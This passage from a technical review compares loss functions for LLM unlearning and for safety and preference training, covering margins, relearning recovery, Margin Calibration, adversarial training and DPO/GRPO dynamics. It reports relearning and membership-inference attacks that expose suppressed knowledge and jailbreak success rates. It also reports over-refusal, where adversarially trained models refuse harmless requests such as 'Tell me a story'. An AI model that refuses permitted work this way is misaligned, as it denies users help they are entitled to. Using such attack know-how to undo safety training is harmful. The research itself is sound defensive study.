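They used the fourteen methods to make Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters forget 10% of the TOFU authors. The gap was positive in 41 of the 42 cases, a pattern they call the margin cliff. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, which had lost much of its general ability. On the smallest model, the reference's average margin was −4.0, so the right token was typically about a fiftieth as likely as its strongest competitor. The fourteen methods stopped at margins between −2.3, where the right token was about a tenth as likely as its competitor, and −0.1, where it was nearly as likely.

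They then ran the twenty-example relearning test on each model. The table gives results for the smallest model. Overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures the words shared with the true answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Does its push fade as the token becomes unlikely? | Average margin | Overlap after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | No | −2.33 | 0.43 |
| RMU | No | −1.22 | 0.47 |
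| UNDIAL | No | −0.14 | 0.38 |
| NPO | Yes | −2.03 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO | Yes | −0.59 | 0.46 |
| JensUn | Yes | −0.56 | 0.45 |

Models with larger margins showed more recovery, with rank correlations of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 at the three sizes. But each calculation pools the unlearned models with versions that Yin and colleagues trained further with their own loss. Those versions have much lower margins and much lower recovery, and this difference between the groups accounts for part of the correlation. Among the original unlearned models alone, the correlations are about 0.60, 0.63 and 0.66, calculated from the published figures. Five of the fourteen methods are NPO or variants of it with nearly identical scores, so even these correlations rest on fewer than fourteen independent cases.

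*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different measure, an estimate of how accessible the forgotten knowledge still is before any relearning. Models with higher accessibility needed fewer fine-tuning steps to recover (rank correlation of −0.70). The correlation between accessibility and recovery was only 0.33 after controlling for how much the models appeared to have forgotten and how useful they still were. The measure also couldn't predict which facts would return.

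The cliff is much less clear on MUSE News. Eleven of the thirteen methods tested there stopped at a margin within about 1.1 of the reference's, and some stopped below it. Relearning also brought back very little, with an average overlap of 0.05.

On TOFU, the average overlap after relearning was 0.41, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. Even a retrained model, which never saw the true answers, shares many words with them because it writes in the same style. Di Gennaro and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.40 for a retrained Llama-2-7B with no relearning, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured 0.38 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama. NPO's 0.35 is slightly below both scores. Part of the recovery is probably a damaged model learning to write normal answers again.

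But some facts do return. When asked for the name of an author born in Taipei, a model unlearned with gradient difference answered "Chen Wei". After relearning, it gave the correct name, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, although this question was not among the twenty. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, which counts a success only when the author's exact full name appears, also reports names returning after gradient ascent and NPO.

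### Is saturation the cause?

The theory behind the cliff starts from a simple inequality. If the unwanted token has probability p, its strongest competitor has a probability of at most 1 − p, so

answer margin ≥ log( p / (1 − p) )

The right-hand side is the token's log-odds, so a lower bound on the average log-odds is also a lower bound on the average margin. Yin and colleagues assume that when training converges, the retain loss keeps the average log-odds above such a bound. If the bound is higher than the reference's margin, the gap must be positive.

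The inequality's conclusion depends almost entirely on this assumption. In its favour, they point out that about 44% of the word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set, so suppressing one set should eventually raise the loss on the other. A saturating loss pushes less and less against this resistance until the two balance. They also measured the log-odds of the finished models, and in 34 of the 42 cases it was above the reference's margin. That confirms the conclusion for those models, but it doesn't show what kept the log-odds up, because stopping any method early would give the same result.

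Saturation can't explain the whole pattern, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. Gradient difference and RMU still produce a gradient when a token is already improbable, and UNDIAL's gradient vanishes only when the model matches its fixed target. Yin and colleagues assume the floor for these methods. Yet all three stopped above the reference at every size, apart from the one collapsed model. In the table, gradient difference also reached the lowest margin and still gave back more than NPO did.

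Other studies attribute the fragility to something other than the shape of the loss. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training all regained the TOFU answers rapidly, while a retrained model resisted best. That comparison plots the gain from each model's own starting score, which makes a retrained model look more resistant because it starts higher. Still, a retrained model has no stored answers to recover, and its margin is exactly the reference's, so its resistance can't come from extra suppression.

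*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions of the model's internal representations, which further fine-tuning easily restores, and leaves the minor ones almost untouched. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, training on similarly worded questions about other people was enough to trigger recovery, which the paper attributes to the uniform phrasing of the forget set. After enough gradient ascent, training on other facts about the forgotten authors didn't bring their names back. The paper proposes paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning, which a developer can do with any loss.

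There is also evidence that the loss matters, such as the faster recovery of the NPO and SimNPO models in Batorski and Swoboda's WMDP test. The four-bit rounding test by Di Gennaro and colleagues gives a more mixed result, and suggests that an unbounded loss such as gradient difference can leave recoverable knowledge behind too. Rounding raised the gradient difference model's score for knowledge of the Harry Potter books from 0 to 29, although the model still couldn't recite them. The retrained reference scored 24 after the same rounding.

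### Margin Calibration

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose, Margin Calibration, is a short extra round of training for a model that has already gone through unlearning. It uses a smoothed hinge on the answer margin, and takes the required margin for each token from the retrained reference:

(1/κ) log( 1 + exp( κ (m − m_ref) ) )

Here m is the trained model's margin at that token, m_ref is the reference's, and κ sets the sharpness. The push on the margin is σ(κ(m − m_ref)). With the paper's setting of κ = 5, the push is 0.99 when the margin is one unit above the reference's, 0.5 when they are equal and 0.007 when it is one unit below. A token with a probability of 0.001 therefore still gets a nearly full push if its margin under the reference is much lower. Margin Calibration is also a bounded loss, since it can't fall below zero, but its push fades as the margin drops below the reference's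 rather than as the token's probability nears zero.

To protect other abilities, the extra round adds a KL penalty that keeps predictions on general instructions close to the reference model's. It also still uses the original unlearning method's loss. The round takes 80 steps, or about three minutes on the smallest model.

Margin Calibration reduced recovery for all fourteen methods, lowering the average overlap after relearning on twenty examples from 0.41 to 0.18. It also helped in every other tested combination of method, model and forget set. An attacker who knew about the defence and trained directly to raise the margins did no better than an ordinary one. After a hundred relearning examples, no calibrated model exceeded 0.33, while the originals scored between 0.36 and 0.58. For some models, though, the extra round mainly delayed recovery. The overlap for RMU rose from 0.03 after twenty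 examples to 0.32 after a hundred.

Average utility on TOFU fell from 0.27 to 0.11. (The paper's main results give a larger fall, from 0.44, because they use a different evaluator for the models before the extra round.) General knowledge fell less, at least in larger models. MMLU accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its earlier value for eleven of the fourteen methods on both the 3B and 8B models. On the 1B model, three methods dropped to between 26% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. JensUn lost little on the 1B model but fell from 67% to 24% on the 8B model.

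A low relearning score means little if the model no longer works. Plain gradient ascent scored 0.04 after relearning, far better than the average for Margin Calibration, but its utility was zero. RMU's utility was also zero after the extra round. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that three collapsed 8B models recovered almost nothing. Most of the recovery occurred in models that had changed without collapsing, and the methods that looked best before relearning tended to lose the most suppression afterward. A fair comparison would need to match the models on utility first.

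### Where the extra robustness comes from

Two further experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that only part of the improvement comes from the hinge. In the first, they switched off the original forget term during the extra round for the model unlearned with gradient difference. The overlap after relearning rose from 0.16 to 0.30, so much of this model's resistance to relearning had come from continued gradient ascent.

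The second experiment addresses the common case where a developer has no retrained reference, so the original model's margins before unlearning serve as the target. The unlearned model is mostly below those margins already, so the hinge is largely inactive, yet the average overlap was still only 0.20. According to the theory, more training with the same loss shouldn't help, because it leads to the same stopping point. This variant also replaces the KL penalty with a hinge on retained text, which may have contributed. Its utility was even lower, at 0.07.

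Their theory favours pushing past the reference, because a deeper margin gives an attacker more to undo. They prove that N relearning updates, each of length at most s, can raise the gap only to

gap after ≤ gap before + N G s + ½ L N s² + c

where G and L limit the slope and curvature of the average margin, and c is a small constant. For three models, from gradient difference, NPO and UNDIAL, they measured actual rises of 102, 7.2 and 1.0, while estimates of the bound were about 12,600, 335 and 53. The bound is thus too loose to guarantee anything in practice. The first two rises were also larger than the extra depth that those models had gained below the reference, about 91 and 4. Their answers still overlapped little with the true ones, so the margin at a single position doesn't fully determine what a model can recover.

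### The cost of going too far

Margin Calibration far overshoots its target. The hinge never raises a token's probability back up, and on the smallest model the average gap ended at −31 instead of zero. Only two of the fourteen models passed TOFU's forget-quality test, and they were the two closest to the reference, with gaps of −0.9 and −1.0. None had passed before the extra round.

Outsiders can also detect the overshoot. A membership attack based on the prediction loss had an average AUC of 0.85 before the extra round and 0.17 after it. An AUC of 0.17 is as revealing as one of 0.83, because the attacker can reverse the guesses. Across five such attacks, the average distance from the chance level of 0.5 barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32. On MUSE News, where the attacks had been close to chance, the average distance rose from 0.03 to 0.23. However, *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting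 in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) warns that limiting the gradients to avoid such overshoot can leave sensitive text insufficiently suppressed.

Yin and colleagues tried ending the extra round earlier, when the gap reached −2, −5 or −10. With gradient difference, utility was zero each time, so the damage doesn't come only from training too long. They also tried multiplying each token's hinge by 1 − p_ref, where p_ref is the reference's probability for that token. This removes most of the pressure on words that any competent model would predict. For NPO, it raised utility from 0.21 to 0.29, while the overlap after relearning rose only from 0.25 to 0.28. It lowered utility for gradient difference and SimNPO, whose original losses were still pushing down the likelihood of the unwanted text.

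### Target bands

A loss can also push back when suppression goes too far. Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, gives each forget text a target band for its average prediction loss per token. The band comes from texts that the model was not trained on, matched for features such as length. For the MUSE News experiments, the lower limit a is the median loss on the matched texts under the original model, and the upper limit b is the 90th percentile. If s is the current loss on a forget text, training minimises

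h(a − s) + γ h(s − b), where h(u) = τ log( 1 + exp(u/τ) )

plus a small penalty on the size of the weight changes. The first term pushes the loss up while it is below the band, and the second pushes it down once it is above. The net upward push is

σ( (a − s)/τ ) − γ σ( (s − b)/τ )

In an example from Yao, a memorised answer starts with a loss of 0.4, and the band runs from 1.4 to 2.2. The table shows the push with the MUSE News settings, τ = 0.25 and γ = 0.5.

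| Loss on the forget text | Net upward push |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.98 |
| 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 1.9 | about 0 |
| 2.2 | −0.21 |
| 3.0 | −0.48 |

The two terms balance at a loss of about 1.9, where the typical token has a probability of 0.15. This objective has a minimum at a moderate probability, unlike gradient ascent or a saturating loss.

In practice, few texts ended up inside their bands. On a validation sample from MUSE News, 30% of the texts were above the band after 40 steps, compared with 47% when Yao left out the upper term. Ten steps later, the shares had risen to 56% and 80%. The upper term slowed the overshoot but didn't stop it, presumably because updates for texts still below their bands also raised the loss on the others. So Yao still had to choose a stopping point, and picked the saved model with closest to half of the texts below the band. The right stopping point also varied between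 runs. With a different random seed, 93% of the texts were still below the band after 50 steps.

In the full evaluation on MUSE News, only 13% of the forget texts were inside the band, compared with 14% for SimNPO. The two methods also scored nearly the same on retained knowledge (38.7 and 38.3) and on knowledge of the forget texts (45.8 and 45.7). An attack based on the prediction loss still distinguished forget texts from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.95, down from 0.98. One likely reason is that the bands stay fixed while the model changes. The average loss rose by 0.98 on the forget texts but also by 0.91 on the retained ones. If it rose similarly on unseen texts, the forget texts would still be easier to predict than unseen ones, even inside their bands.

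On TOFU, Yao used only the lower limit, so no upper limit counteracted the suppression. Over three runs, H2DF gave almost the same results as gradient difference, although it trained on retained text only at every tenth step instead of every step. Gradient ascent suppressed the answers slightly more on average, but its results varied about four times as much between runs. The model had initially learned TOFU's fictional authors only weakly, with an average loss of 1.0 on answers about them, so this was easier than the usual TOFU task.

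### Stopping when the margins are low enough

MASC, the margin method of Di Gennaro and colleagues, stops training once few enough forget-set tokens remain above its threshold. The stopping times were consistent: five runs on TOFU took 80 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5, and every run on MUSE Books took 40. But the rule doesn't work as a general stopping rule for other losses. Under gradient difference and SimNPO, the share of tokens above the threshold hardly changed over the same amount of training, so the rule would not have stopped those runs.

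Whether MASC stops in the right place depends on the measure. On TOFU, the overlap between its answers and the forgotten ones was 0.37, close to the retrained reference's 0.40. But it still gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.33, more than twice the reference's 0.15. On MUSE, the ideal privacy leakage is zero. MASC scored 42 on the news articles, which means it suppressed them too much. It scored −49 on the books, close to the original model's −57, so the books still looked almost as much like training data as before.

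Neither Yao nor Di Gennaro and colleagues tested relearning, so it isn't clear how well a model that stops near the reference's level would resist it. The closest evidence comes from the two models that passed the forget-quality test after Margin Calibration. Relearning on twenty examples brought their overlap to only about 0.20, but their utility was 0.07 and 0.04, so the low recovery may be due as much to damage as to forgetting.

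## Do the same choices matter in safety fine-tuning and preference training?

In safety fine-tuning and preference training, each prompt usually comes with one answer to discourage and another to encourage, whereas in unlearning the developer often has no better answer to offer. Probability taken from the discouraged answer can go to the encouraged one, so it might matter less that the negative-likelihood loss has no minimum. Too much suppression also matters less than in unlearning, as long as the model still answers harmless questions.

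### What a second answer changes

Suppose a harmful request has two possible answers, a harmful one that begins with "Sure" and a safe one that begins with "Sorry". A loss that lowers the log-likelihood of the first and raises that of the second, with equal weights, contains this term for the first token:

log p(Sure) − log p(Sorry) = z(Sure) − z(Sorry)

The softmax normaliser cancels in the paired loss, so the gradient is 1 on the logit of "Sure", −1 on that of "Sorry" and zero on all others. The log-probability hinge has the same gradients while it is active. If the two words start at 0.90 and 0.06, as in the three-token example, four steps of size 0.5 raise "Sorry" to 0.73 under either loss. A hinge with a margin of one then has zero gradient. The paired loss continues to lower the answer margin by one at every step and has no minimum.

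Adding a safe answer therefore determines where the harmful answer's probability goes, but not how far training lowers it. The safe answer also helps only where the two answers diverge. The harmful answer's second token follows "Sure", where the safe answer offers no alternative, so the loss applies plain gradient ascent to that token.

### Toward and away terms

A jailbreak is a prompt that someone has altered so that a model answers a harmful request it would normally refuse. Adversarial training generates such attacks during fine-tuning and trains the model to refuse them. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) searched for attacks made of real text, which takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead made small changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's words, and needed about 300 times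 less computation.

Both methods use a toward term, −log p(safe answer), and an away term for the harmful answer. They also train on harmless conversations, which serve as a retain set. The away terms differ. According to Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Mazeika and colleagues used −log(1 − p), the saturating unlikelihood loss. Xhonneux and colleagues used log p, which has no lower bound. (Confusingly, they call their own version "unlikelihood".)

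Xhonneux and colleagues also tried the saturating version and report a considerably worse trade-off. They couldn't find a setting that made a model robust and kept it useful, though they give no figures. One possible reason is that their formulas use the probability of the whole answer, which is usually too small for the unlikelihood loss to have much effect. The loss might have worked better if applied token by token.

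The model that Mazeika and colleagues trained suggests that a saturating away term can work to some extent. When Xhonneux and colleagues tested it, it resisted an automated text-search attack on all 40 harmful prompts and scored 62% on MMLU, but it answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless requests. The Zephyr-7B model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained answered 99% of them. The two methods used different attacks and amounts of training as well as different away terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

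The harmful training prompts were mostly blunt commands, and the model trained by Mazeika and colleagues refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?". In unlearning, refusals similarly spread from questions about forgotten authors to questions about retained authors, which look similar. Common benchmarks can miss this problem because evaluators usually run them without the chat format. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions into that format, the Mazeika model refused 308 and their own Zephyr model refused 217.

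### Cut-offs

In early runs, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the away term tended to dominate training, and that models with a very high away loss stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore gave each term a cut-off. If L is the harmful answer's log-likelihood and c the cut-off, the away term becomes

L, while L is above c

0.999c + 0.001L, once L is at or below c

This follows the description in their appendix. The formula in their main text reverses the inequality, which would start lowering the answer's probability only once it was already low.

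Apart from the small remainder, the away term equals c + max(0, L − c), a hinge with a fixed threshold. The threshold applies to the harmful answer's own likelihood, whereas a margin compares that likelihood with a competitor's. The early steps are identical to gradient ascent. Below the threshold, the push falls to a thousandth of its earlier size, so each further step has little effect, although the loss still has no minimum.

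The usual setting was c = −5, with −7.5 for Llama-2. The meaning of these numbers depends on whether L is a total over the answer or an average per token, which neither paper specifies when describing the cut-offs. If L is an average, the loss stops pushing the answer's probability down when a typical token has a probability of 0.7%. If L is a total, a 20-token answer reaches −5 while its typical token still has a probability of 78%, and the model would often still write the answer. The average seems more likely, and training software commonly computes L that way.

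Fu and Wang found that these cut-offs reduced utility too much, so they relaxed the cut-off on the away term from −5 to −3 and the one on the toward loss from 0.5 to 1. With the cut-offs read as per-token averages, training now stops suppressing a harmful response when its typical token falls to a probability of 5% instead of 0.7%, and stops reinforcing the refusal when its typical token reaches 37% instead of 61%. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate (%) against an older OpenAI model, with Llama-3-70B as the judge.

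| Model | Before training | Strict cut-offs (toward 0.5, away −5) | Relaxed cut-offs (toward 1, away −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 23.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 71.1 | 77.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 12.1 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 38.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 52.5 | 45.7 |

Relaxing the strict cut-offs raised utility on four of the six models, lowered it on Llama-3.1 and hardly changed it on Llama-2. Adversarial training with the strict cut-offs had lowered utility by 38 points on average, and relaxing them recovered only about three. Fu and Wang changed both cut-offs at once, so we can't tell from the table which one mattered. The table also covers only utility, so it is unclear how much robustness was lost.

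The weight on the adversarial terms may matter more than the cut-offs. Fu and Wang's own method lowers that weight from 0.5 to 0.1 and adds a penalty that evens out the singular values of the model's embedding matrix. It raised Vicuna's win rate from 37% to 65%, while the success rate of the text-search attack rose only from 13% to 16%. But Llama-3.1's win rate fell from 46% to 30%. Since the weight and the penalty changed together, the results don't separate their effects.

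### Aiming for a fixed gap

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a loss with a finite target, adapted from a preference method called identity preference optimization (IPO). Let G measure how much more strongly the trained model favours the safe answer than the original model does:

G = log [ p(safe) / p₀(safe) ] − log [ p(harmful) / p₀(harmful) ]

The loss is (G − 1/(2β))². Its gradient with respect to G shrinks as G approaches 1/(2β), is zero there, and reverses if G goes further. (The published formula has a minus sign in front, which would drive G away from the target.)

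With β = 0.25 the target is 2, so the ratio of the safe answer's likelihood to the harmful one's must become e², or about 7.4, times what it was under the original model. The change needed in training can be much larger, because the original model is given the plain prompt while the trained model is given the attacked one. Suppose the refusal's log-likelihood is 15 units higher than the harmful answer's under the original model, and the attack makes it 10 units lower. Training then has to move the difference by 27 units, 25 of them to undo the attack.

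This version used no harmless conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that the loss implicitly keeps the model close to the original. For any one pair, however, it constrains only the difference between the two answers, and both could become much less likely without changing G. The finite target may do more to keep the model close, because the loss stops increasing G once G reaches the target.

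The table compares the two losses. One attack adds text found by an automated search, and the other has a second model rewrite the request. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Loss | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Added-text attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Before training | 69.4 | 97.5 | 25 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | Toward and away, with cut-offs | 67.3 | 65 | 5 | 40 |
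| Phi-3-mini | Fixed gap | 67.2 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B | Before training | 38.9 | 100 | 70 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-2B | Toward and away, with cut-offs | 38.3 | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma-2B | Fixed gap | 37.5 | 100 | 17.5 | 12.5 |

On Phi-3-mini, the fixed gap gave fewer needless refusals and stopped every attack of both kinds. On Gemma-2B, neither loss was clearly better. Each attack used only 40 prompts, so a single prompt accounts for 2.5 points. The fixed-gap runs also made 20 passes over the data instead of five.

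The size of the target gap matters, as margin size does in unlearning. On Gemma-2B, increasing β from near zero to 0.5 shrank the target gap to 1 and raised MMLU from about 25% (chance level) to 38%. But it also made attacks much easier, reducing the attacker's loss from 6.1 to 0.8.

The attacks used in training mattered more than either loss. When Xhonneux and colleagues left them out, neither IPO nor NPO changed the added-text attack's success rate by more than 2.5 points on Gemma-2B or Phi-3-mini. NPO, the saturating loss, lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more than IPO did: by 2.1 points compared with 0.1 on Gemma-2B, and by 6.4 compared with 4.1 on Phi-3-mini.

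### Both answers can become less likely

DPO, the most common preference loss, also depends only on a difference. If G now compares the winning answer with the losing one, the loss is

(1/β) log( 1 + e^(−βG) )

DPO training raises the winning answer's log-likelihood and lowers the losing answer's, each with weight σ(−βG), where G is the gap between the answers. The weight starts at ½ and shrinks as G grows, so DPO saturates when the gap is large. The loss can't fall below zero.

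The loss depends only on the size of the gap G, not on how it arises. G is 20 if the winning answer gains 10 units of log-likelihood and the losing one loses 10, but also if the winning answer loses 10 and the losing one loses 30. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 6.9 to 1.3 in both cases. The pairwise hinge and IPO losses also depend only on G.

At a single position with independent logits, the winning token would never become less likely. For a small step of size η, its log-probability changes by

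η σ(−βG) (1 − p_w + p_l)

where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the winning and losing tokens, and this is always positive. The decline must come from parameters that several words or positions share.

For example, let each word's logit be the dot product of a word vector with the model's features. Give "No" the vector (1, 0), "Never" the vector (1.2, −0.4) and "Yes" the vector (−1, 0.5). Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the features along the difference of their vectors, (−0.2, 0.4). Adding this difference to the features changes the logit of "No" by −0.2, that of "Never" by −0.4 and that of "Yes" by +0.4. "No" has risen relative to "Never", as intended, but both have fallen relative to "Yes". Training also adjusts the word vectors, which favours "No", so whether "No" becomes more likely depends on which effect is larger.

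In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this effect in experiments. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply increased the probability of "Yes". They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests. The models already refused most of these requests, so both the winning and losing answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Training lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% on Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% on Llama-3-8B, with similar drops on test prompts.

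DPO's loss already has a lower bound, so a missing bound can't explain this result. The losing answers were too similar to the winning ones, so lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of others. Replacing DPO with a hinge loss might limit the harm by stopping the updates sooner, but the initial updates would still move the model in the wrong direction.

Ordinary preference data can also contain similar pairs. In UltraFeedback, for example, several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the winner. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports large falls in the likelihood of both winning and losing answers after DPO, on test data as well as training data. Razin and colleagues recommend discarding the pairs that lower the likelihood of the winning answer. This protects the winning answers but leaves less data for training.

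### When negative weight exceeds positive weight

In reward training, answers carry positive or negative weights instead of coming in pairs. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, work out when this can settle. Take one prompt and a fixed set of stored answers. Let P be the total positive weight and N the total negative weight. Let M₊ be the distribution of the rewarded answers and M₋ that of the penalised ones. The total push on the logits is

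P (M₊ − p) − N (M₋ − p)

where p is the model's current distribution. With ρ = N/P, the push is zero at

p* = M₊ + [ρ/(1 − ρ)] (M₊ − M₋)

Training on the rewarded answers alone would take the model to M₊. With negative examples, the model converges to a point beyond M₊, further from M₋. Suppose the only two answers are "romance" and "historical", and "romance" makes up 60% of the rewarded answers and 30% of the penalised ones.

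| Negative weight divided by positive weight | Where the probability of "romance" settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.57 or more | nowhere, because p* would reach or exceed 1 |

When ρ is below one and p* is a valid distribution with no zeros, the resting point is stable. When ρ equals one, the logits drift forever unless M₊ and M₋ are the same. When ρ is above one, Huo and colleagues prove that no stable resting point exists. Unless training starts exactly at an unstable resting point, the logits eventually leave every bounded region. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the logits still never exceeds √2 in length, so the logits drift persistently, as they do under gradient ascent, but don't explode.

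A harmful answer usually doesn't appear among the rewarded ones. The formula would then give it a negative probability, which is impossible, so its logit keeps falling even if N is small. The relative probabilities of the other answers can still converge if the positive weight exceeds the negative weight.

Xhonneux and colleagues weighted the toward and away terms of their loss equally, so ρ = 1 on the harmful prompts, which helps explain why they needed cut-offs. DPO also weights its two answers equally, but that shared weight shrinks as the margin between them grows, which slows the drift.

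Huo and colleagues propose keeping the push against a wrong answer at full strength until the answer's log-probability falls below a threshold, then shrinking it as a power of the answer's probability. They tested this on arithmetic puzzles, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a fixed bank of right and wrong solutions. With eight attempts per puzzle, the model solved 15.7% with this method, 14.2% when they scaled down all negative weights equally, and 14.0% when they used no negative examples. These are the best results from a tuning search with two random seeds, so the differences may be partly luck. The model trained with DPO solved 8.5%, and a third of its answers weren't valid expressions, compared with under 1% for the new method.

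### Stored answers and fresh ones

The theorem assumes that the data and weights stay fixed while the model trains indefinitely. Many reward methods instead have the model write new answers as it learns. If the model writes a bad answer with probability p, the penalty applies only that often. The expected push on the answer's logit is then p(1 − p), which is the gradient of p itself. Fresh sampling therefore turns gradient ascent into a saturating loss, because answers the model no longer writes are no longer penalized. A bad answer in a fixed data set gets the full push every time it comes up, however improbable it has become.

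*RIFT*, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives stored answers the same fading push. For an answer with reward r, it minimises

−r log p, if r is positive

−r p, if r is negative

The second line replaces the logarithm with a linear function of p, so a penalised answer contributes a loss between zero and −r, the size of its penalty. Liu and colleagues value this function because its slope in p is constant. But the gradient with respect to the logits still shrinks in proportion to p when p is small, as it does in weighted gradient ascent with α = 1.

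In the RIFT experiments, several models wrote eight answers to each of 3,000 maths problems. Right answers received a reward of 1 and wrong ones −0.2. After RIFT training on these answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 37.0% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 25.6% after training on the right answers alone and 31.0% with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 48.7% with RIFT, 45.8% with right answers alone and 40.7% with DPO. RIFT also used about half as much memory as DPO because it doesn't need a reference model.

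These results don't show that the linear penalty is responsible. As written, the formula again uses the probability of the whole answer, which is so small for a long solution that the penalty would have almost no effect. A token-by-token implementation would avoid this problem. Changing the negative reward from −0.2 to −0.8 moved the average score by less than one point, which could mean that the method is robust or that the penalty does little. RIFT also used a fifth of the learning rate of the right-answers-only baseline, and the main comparisons leave out the log penalty that RIFT replaces.

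### Wrong answers with correct steps

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, samples a group of answers to each question. An answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six out of eight answers are right, each right one gets a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The positive and negative weights always add up to the same size, so GRPO has ρ = 1 when answers are of similar length. At that value, training on stored data would cause endless drift.

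Fresh sampling limits this drift, and so does GRPO's clipping rule. Once the probability of a token in a wrong answer falls below 1 − ε times its value at sampling, the token's gradient is zero. If ε is 0.2, the loss stops lowering the probability after a 20% fall. This is a hinge whose threshold resets with each new round of answers.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how one GRPO update on each question, always starting from the same model, changed the log-likelihood of the right answers. For some questions, the log-likelihood barely rose or even fell. When they set all the negative weights to zero, the gains were much larger, often several times as large.

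The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. For example, one wrong answer to a problem about the number of odd primes below 30 listed the primes correctly and explained the method, but then left out 29 and counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token of that answer equally, including the correct steps. Deng and colleagues show that penalising a token does more harm to a right answer when the model's internal features and prediction errors at that token are similar to those at tokens in the right answer. The same kind of overlap damages retained text in unlearning.

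Removing the negative updates altogether lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five maths benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. That is weak evidence for keeping them, since a single question on the smallest benchmark accounts for about half of the difference. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that most harm the right answers raised the average from 41.1% to 41.9%. It also raised the average from 27.0% to 28.5% on a general 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 33.9% to 36.3% on a 3-billion-parameter one. Selecting tokens evidently helps here too, as Zhou and colleagues found it did for unlearning.

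### The role of negative updates over a whole run

A single update may not show what the negative part of a loss does over thousands of steps. In their probing study, Wang and colleagues measured this by taking the dot product of two gradients at each checkpoint. One gradient came from the prediction loss on the final model's answers, and the other came from either the positive or the negative part of the training loss. A positive dot product means that this part of the training loss is moving the model towards those answers. These scores closely matched the actual effect of single updates.

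With DPO, on prompts from a different data set, the winning answers at first moved the model towards its final behaviour while the losing answers opposed that change. Later in training, these roles reversed. Wang and colleagues then removed each part during the phase when it opposed the final behaviour. The model's win rate fell in both cases, which suggests the opposing part was useful. They compare it to a regulariser, which restrains training, but the removal test can't show why it helps.

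They also tried a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the winning answers to the losing ones, and it beat standard DPO on all the models tested. Ending training on negative updates alone would be risky with plain gradient ascent. It is safer with DPO, which gives little weight to a pair once the gap between its winning and losing answers is wide.

In GRPO and an older reward method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the negative updates opposed the positive ones throughout training. With PPO, the combined gradient was far from zero but almost at right angles to the direction of the final answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative updates keep the model exploring other answers instead of settling early on the ones that currently score well. They improved on both methods by adjusting the strength of the negative updates. Their schedules included weakening the updates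 periodically, rescaling them by a constant and, for GRPO, strengthening them gradually as the model solved more of the questions.
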